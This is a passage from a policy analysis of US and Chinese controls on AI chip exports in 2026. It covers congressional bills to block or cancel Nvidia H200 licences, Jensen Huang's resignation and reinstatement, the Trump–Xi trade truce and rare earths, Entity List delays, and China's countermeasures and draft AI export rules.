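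Cancellation could also affect the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, because both texts require a licence for transfers within a country as well as for exports. If Nvidia still owned the chips, it could not transfer them to Alibaba or Tencent without a new licence.

### Blocking a single sale

Mast's amendment would let Congress block an individual H200 licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. The notice clause in the April Senate bill includes no such power, and Banks's summary does not mention one.

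A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and then go to the president. A president whose own officials had proposed the licence would almost certainly veto it, and Congress could override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would take:

- in the House, 2/3 × 435 = 290 votes;
- in the Senate, 2/3 × 100 = 66.7, so 67 votes.

Trump would need the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators to save the sale. The committee's 42 to 2 vote is a poor guide to how many would oppose him, because members were voting for a right to review sales in general. Republicans voting to block a particular licence would be rejecting a decision by their own president.

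Congress would also have little time. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, or 11 to 12 calendar days. If Trump used all of them before vetoing it, Congress would have about 18 days in total to pass the measure in both chambers and override the veto. The clause also provides no fast track through the Senate, where opponents can usually delay a measure unless 60 senators vote to end debate.

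### What fifty years of arms sales suggest

Mast took the idea from the Arms Export Control Act, which has required the government to notify Congress of major arms sales since 1976. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against sales under that law but have never blocked a sale with one. They came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate fell well short of an override.

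Khawam argues that this record understates Congress's influence, because Congress exerts most of it before the formal notice. The State Department usually shows planned sales to the committees in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a senior member objects and places a "hold", the department generally waits and negotiates. Some sales are changed or dropped at this point, so a count of failed resolutions misses them.

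However, holds have no legal force and depend on goodwill. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for AI chips, since the act is meant to constrain an administration that disagrees with the act's purpose.

Advance notice could still matter without a hold. Mast's committee did not publish records of BIS's approvals through May until November. Under the act, lawmakers would have seen the application for Tencent's 150,000 chips at least a month before BIS could approve it. Mast's version also allows a joint resolution to name the buyer and the number of chips, so Congress could force a public debate about a particular sale even when it had no realistic chance of stopping it.

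### The president's powers and the satellite precedent

Some opponents argue that the act would intrude on the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs. Khawam replies that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and that the president controls exports because Congress delegated that power by statute. Congress can therefore take some of it back.

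A joint resolution is also legally safer than the one-chamber vetoes the Supreme Court struck down in 1983, because both chambers pass it and the president can reject it. No court has found the arms-sales procedure unconstitutional. An outright ban on Blackwell sales has precedents too, including a law that prohibits arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism.

The better objection to the chip bills is about policy. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, argues that they would repeat a mistake he voted for in 1998. That year, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the defence bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls.

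The comparison with the satellite rules fits the MATCH Act better than the AI OVERWATCH Act. The satellite rules burdened sales to friendly countries, which gave customers there a reason to avoid American parts, and the MATCH Act would likewise pressure Dutch and Japanese equipment makers. The AI OVERWATCH Act concentrates on China, Russia and a few other adversaries. Its April text would make exports elsewhere easier by exempting approved American cloud companies from some licences when they keep control of the chips. China has an incentive to replace American chips in any case, and it cannot yet make enough of its own.

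### Huang's resignation and return

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026).

Harvey Jones, the board's chair, later told investors that Huang had disclosed personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Press reports linked Huang to a woman who, according to US intelligence officials, had been recruited by China's spy agency. NPR said it had not independently confirmed the reports (*Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). The Chinese government called the espionage allegations unfounded.

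Jones ruled out Huang's return on 17 November, during the same earnings call in which Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Six days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang. *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump publicly praised the decision, and Eastland reports that Trump helped bring it about.

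The government's part in Huang's return gave critics a new argument, because the administration that decides on Nvidia's licences had also vouched for him while investigations continued. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited the reinstatement that day as a reason for Congress to act on chip exports. At the hearing on 3 December, Warren accused Huang of having lied about what he knew of chips being diverted to China.

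### How much the crisis changed

The chip bills had broad support before the crisis. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three, and they had been in the Senate's package since July. The crisis weakened the opposition more than it added support. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had removed the GAIN AI Act at the same stage of the negotiations. In November 2026, Nvidia was under investigation and briefly without Huang, its best-connected lobbyist, and any lawmaker who took its side risked awkward questions.

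The timing suggests that the crisis was not the only cause. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and Jeffries, who is poised to become Speaker, promised on 9 November to work to keep the chip provisions in the defence bill. Mast disclosed the White House's additions the same day, three days before Nvidia announced the resignation. Republicans who wanted to shape the bill already had a reason to finish it before January.

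The crisis also led Nvidia to make a concession. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where the chips are. This will make it harder for Nvidia to argue that the Chip Security Act's requirements are impossible to meet.

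### What the next Congress could do

If the defence bill does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, all three chip bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Warren would be in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, because she is its senior Democrat.

Democratic majorities could pass a stricter bill through the House fairly easily. In the Senate they would probably need Republican votes to end debate, and in both chambers they will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto. Their best opportunity would probably be the next defence bill, due at the end of 2027. If Congress enacts the 18-month ban this December, the 2027 bill would also be a convenient place to extend it before Blackwell sales become possible in mid-2028.

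In the meantime, the new chairs can also apply pressure by calling Kessler and Huang to testify and by demanding licensing files. The Export Control Reform Act allows them to publish confidential records, as Mast did. BIS might become more cautious if its officials expected to defend each large approval in public. This would not end licensed sales, but it could make new licences rarer and slower to obtain.

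### Whether licences matter if Nvidia will not ship

Nvidia has left licensed sales out of its forecast and had no plans for further shipments when Kress spoke in November. For now, this decision limits H200 deliveries more than anything Congress is considering. But Nvidia could reverse it quickly, and Huang still wants to sell to China. If Nvidia still has the large stock of H200s it reportedly held in August, it would not have to wait for new production.

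The cancellation clause would matter most if Nvidia decided to resume shipments. BIS licences normally last four years, so those issued in spring 2026 could remain usable until 2030 unless they set an earlier date. If Nvidia still had its licences, it could resume shipments as soon as the chips passed laboratory tests and customs. If Congress had cancelled them, BIS would have to refuse new applications until 14 days after it delivered the strategy, then give the committees 30 days' notice. Nvidia would therefore wait at least 44 days after the strategy was delivered, plus the time BIS took to review its application.

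Nvidia's halt does not bind AMD, whose MI325X falls under the same rule. In July BIS cleared AMD chips for a subsidiary of the Chinese software company Kingsoft, according to Forkast. AMD could keep using its licences while Nvidia's went unused, though Beijing would still have to let the chips in.

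## Chip sales in negotiations between Washington and Beijing

A chip sale to China needs permission from both BIS and Chinese officials, and neither needs a legislature's vote to grant it. That makes both permissions easy to trade in negotiations. For example, a US president can delay an export rule to get rare earths, and Beijing can suspend a minerals ban to discourage new chip rules. But either government can withdraw its concession as quickly as it made it.

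### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American buyers had few alternatives for some of these materials. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China also restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.

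Export rules became part of a deal in autumn 2025. On 29 September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced rare-earth controls that covered some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), the ministry presented these controls partly as a response to the new American rule, and their terms resembled those BIS uses to control foreign-made chips.

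Trump and Xi suspended both measures when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China paused its October controls for a year, and the United States delayed its rule on affiliates until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China also promised to end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

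The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* concluded that the deal mostly returned the two countries to their positions before September. Each had given up a restriction that was only weeks old. This is a worrying precedent for anyone who wants export rules to last, because it suggests that a government can introduce a restriction and then win a concession for suspending it. The American rule also had a security purpose, because without it a company on the Entity List can trade through an unlisted subsidiary.

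Finished chips were not part of the truce. The day before the meeting, Trump said he would talk to Xi about the B30A, a Blackwell chip, which drew criticism from members of Congress and his own officials. Afterwards he said that he and Xi had discussed semiconductors but not the most advanced ones, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. Less than six weeks later he announced the H200 sales. The White House's published terms for the truce don't mention the H200, so any link between the truce and the sales is an inference.

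### What the 2026 meetings settled on chips

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 without publishing any agreement on chips. The Shanghai scholar Shen Dingli said in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that China went into the first meeting, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, wanting American semiconductors, jet engines and a change in US policy on Taiwan. The leaders created a Board of Trade, but China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that it covers only non-sensitive goods. Negotiations over chips are therefore left to the leaders and whichever officials they send.

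The two governments described the May meeting differently. The White House announced that China would address American shortages of certain rare earths. China's Commerce Ministry did not mention rare earths in its summary, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said Washington had taken export controls "that are national security issues" off the table, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Greer did not say which controls fall outside that description, which leaves some room for bargaining. China's list of eight results did not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the omission strange, because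 Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Joe Biden. He thinks Beijing left them out because it has become more confident about making its own chips.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule came into force. BIS had announced the rule three days earlier. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, nor did China in its account of the talks, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested selling outdated Blackwells in two or three years.

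| Meeting | Published result on chips and export controls | Published result on the truce and minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | US delays its rule on affiliates for a year | China suspends its October controls for a year |
| Beijing, May 2026 | None | Only the White House mentions a rare-earth pledge |
| Washington, September 2026 | None | Truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None | No further extension |

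Trump and Xi may have said more about chips than either government's official summary shows. Trump told Fox News that he had briefly discussed Jensen Huang's case with Xi, according to Head Topics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Even if the leaders reached a private understanding, companies could not plan around it.

### The delay in adding Chinese companies to the Entity List

Washington's delay in adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List is the best evidence that it has softened its export controls for diplomatic reasons. A committee of several US agencies approved listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. BIS had still not listed them by June 2026 because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report Republic World carried as *US Holds Off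 Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, the month of the Busan truce. Philip Luck of CSIS said it was the longest gap in more than a decade.

DeepSeek and CXMT got more press coverage, but the delay may matter more for obscure companies. Some of these had supplied Russian drones that were recovered in Poland, and dozens had allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. American suppliers already know to be careful with DeepSeek, but they may not know what a small trading company in Shenzhen does until BIS lists it.

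Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kessler in July that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip", AsiaOne reports. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. BIS had said earlier that it used the Entity List and many other tools every day. In September Schumer called Trump the "very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". White House spokesman Kush Desai answered that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

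None of these replies explains why BIS left companies off the list after other agencies had approved their addition. Trump came closer in November, when he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides of the argument, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Although he was speculating about Lutnick's motives, Trump's remark supports Meeks's complaint better than anything his critics had produced.

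The delay is defensible, because rare earths also matter to American security and a listing that provoked Beijing to cut them off could do more harm than good. But the administration has not made that case in detail, and it would have to show that it gained something by waiting. In June, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the delay "a positive signal". Yet Head Topics reports a CSIS estimate that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States are still about 75% below their level before the controls. When BIS added companies to the list in November, it chose Megaspeed and six others in South-East Asia, but not DeepSeek or CXMT.

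### How China has answered the November rule

China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures on 17 November if Washington persisted with the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Beijing had good reason to object, since the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

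So far, however, Beijing has mostly kept the truce going. On 24 November, it extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. Officials could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described the arrangement as a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times.

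Beijing has good reason to wait. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing also sees Trump as a check on American officials who want stricter controls. Cutting off rare earths would hurt Trump and might push him towards those officials.

On 30 November, China's Commerce Ministry and customs administration announced export controls on certain legged robots and their software, which start on 29 December. The official reason was that armies can use the robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The measure could also give Beijing leverage, because China has a near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains, as *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026)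 points out. The controls are weak evidence of retaliation for the remote-access rule, because their thresholds for speed, temperature and joint torque are so detailed that officials probably began writing them well before that rule.

Beijing has also given itself more ways to punish foreign companies. A US government advisory of 30 November lists six recent decrees from China's cabinet, the State Council. One of them, Decree 835, could expose American companies to penalties or asset seizures for obeying US export controls, according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026). Chinese authorities used it in May and August 2026 to forbid cooperation with European Union investigations. They could perhaps apply it to chips too, since Nvidia must give BIS information about its buyers' own customers to get an H200 licence. Beijing would have little reason to do so while it wanted to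 keep Nvidia as a supplier, but could easily do so once it no longer needed the company.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, a month before the remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft covers large models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

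The draft would require a developer to get a licence before exporting the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the draft's limit. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and exporters of open-source AI could get licences automatically.

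These exemptions make the draft a much weaker bargaining tool than gallium. American companies cannot quickly replace a sudden loss of gallium, but they can keep using model weights they have already downloaded. Future models give Beijing more leverage, particularly if Chinese companies stop publishing their best ones.

The draft could also let Beijing control how Chinese companies use rented chips abroad. Deploying a covered model overseas would count as exporting technology, though automatic licences might be available if the Chinese company owns the foreign equipment. A developer that rented a large Malaysian data centre to run its newest model could then need Beijing's permission to deploy the model there, and the data centre could need Washington's permission to serve the developer. H200 sales also need approval from both governments.

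Comments on China's draft controls on AI technology exports closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the truce between Washington and Beijing is and expected Washington to respond with restrictions of its own, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026).

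### The part China's legislature plays

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes broad laws and leaves ministries to decide which goods may cross the border. Its Standing Committee revised the Foreign Trade Law in December 2025, effective 1 March 2026. The law lets the government restrict imports to protect national security or, as the 2004 version already allowed, to build up a particular domestic industry. The revision strengthened the government's powers to restrict trade with foreign organisations that harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The Export Control Law of 2020 authorises reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls.

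Chinese officials therefore don't need a new law to block H200s or withhold gallium. The robot controls followed the usual procedure, in which two government bodies wrote the announcement, the State Council approved it, and the text cited the Export Control Law, the Foreign Trade Law and the Customs Law, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). The State Council also issued the six decrees in the American advisory. Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the decrees codify powers the government has long had, according to ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026).

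A vote would also be a clumsy way to manage chip imports. China's full National People's Congress normally meets once a year, while officials have changed their instructions on the H200 within weeks. A published quota would be easier to challenge than those instructions at the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid limits on import quantities. The Communist Party controls the legislature, so a vote would not reveal or settle much disagreement.

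The two governments' promises are unreliable in different ways. Trump can offer Blackwell chips, but Congress could then ban their sale. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Democratic victories in November have already made it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises. Xi faces no comparable threat from his legislature, but no independent body in China would stop him from breaking a promise to allow chip imports.

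### Why buyers and sellers discount the future

Suppose Washington's permission has a probability p of lasting another year and Beijing's has a probability q. If the two are independent, the chance that neither government withdraws permission for n years is:

chance = (p × q)ⁿ

If each government's permission has an 80% chance of lasting any given year, and the two are independent, there is a 64% chance that both last one year and about a 26% chance that both last three. These probabilities are only illustrative, and the permissions are not really independent, because one government's refusal can provoke the other's. Even so, two fairly reliable permissions can together be a poor basis for a data centre that a company expects to use for several years.

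A Chinese buyer can reasonably buy any H200s available now while writing software that also runs on Huawei's chips. This is the opposite of what American supporters of sales want, and the halt in Nvidia's shipments has given buyers another reason to take this approach. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said companies that had planned to use H200s for inference would have to revise their plans, and he expected a long halt to speed up the move to domestic chips.

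Nvidia also does not count on future Chinese orders. It has left licensed sales out of its forecasts and asked for payment upfront. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Kress said demand for newer chips was strong enough for the remote-access rule to have no effect on total revenue. With so many other customers, Nvidia has little reason to reserve production for a market that either government can close.

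The same uncertainty makes H200 licences less useful in negotiations. Washington cannot get much by threatening to cancel sales that Beijing is blocking anyway. It has more leverage from products that Chinese companies still want and cannot easily replace, such as rented Blackwell chips and Dutch lithography machines. China's control of gallium gives it stronger leverage because American buyers want the metal now.

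### The four combinations of permission and refusal

The table sorts cases by what officials did in practice, since a government can allow a sale on paper while blocking it informally.

| Washington | Beijing | When it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | Allows | A100 before October 2022; H20 before April 2025; some H200s from August 2026 |
| Allows | Refuses | H20 from August 2025; most licensed H200s in 2026 |
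| Refuses | Allows | A100 and H100 from October 2022; H20 from April to July 2025 |
| Refuses | Refuses | H200, briefly in January 2026 |

When both governments allow sales, Nvidia gains revenue, Chinese developers gain compute, and the US government collects its tariff on the H200. Huawei loses some pricing power. The United States gives up part of its lead in exchange for the money and whatever dependence on CUDA the sales create. The small deliveries since August 2026 have mattered more to the companies that received them than to either government.

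If Washington allows sales and Beijing refuses them, Huawei keeps its customers and smugglers keep their high prices. Chinese developers lose the most. Nvidia has unsold stock, and the US Treasury collects little revenue. For Americans who want to deny China compute, the result is almost as good as a ban, and Chinese companies blame Beijing for it. But the licences also give Beijing the option to keep H200s out while Huawei has enough memory to build Ascends, then admit them if the memory runs out. Washington receives nothing for this option, which lasts as long as the licences remain valid and Nvidia is willing to ship.

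When Washington blocks chips that Beijing would allow in, Nvidia loses sales, and Chinese developers pay more or use computing power abroad. Smugglers, Huawei and the owners of data centres in Malaysia benefit, and Beijing gets a grievance to raise in trade talks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips may be an example, since Chinese companies plainly want them, but Beijing has never had to decide whether to admit them in large numbers.

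Both governments briefly blocked the H200 in January 2026, before BIS had approved any sales. This would happen again if Congress cancelled the existing licences while Beijing kept its limits. Huawei would gain a protected market, and Americans who want to deny China the chips would get their ban. Nvidia would lose sales and Chinese AI developers would lose access to the H200, and persuading only one government would not help either of them.

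That last combination, with both governments refusing sales, would be hard to leave. Either government can end sales alone, but restarting them takes both, so the first to relent would get no trade until the other did too. It would also suffer politically at home for a concession that produced no chip sales. Trump and Xi could solve this by relenting together, and they will have a chance to at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce expires. A joint announcement could restart sales, but either government could still stop them again soon afterward.
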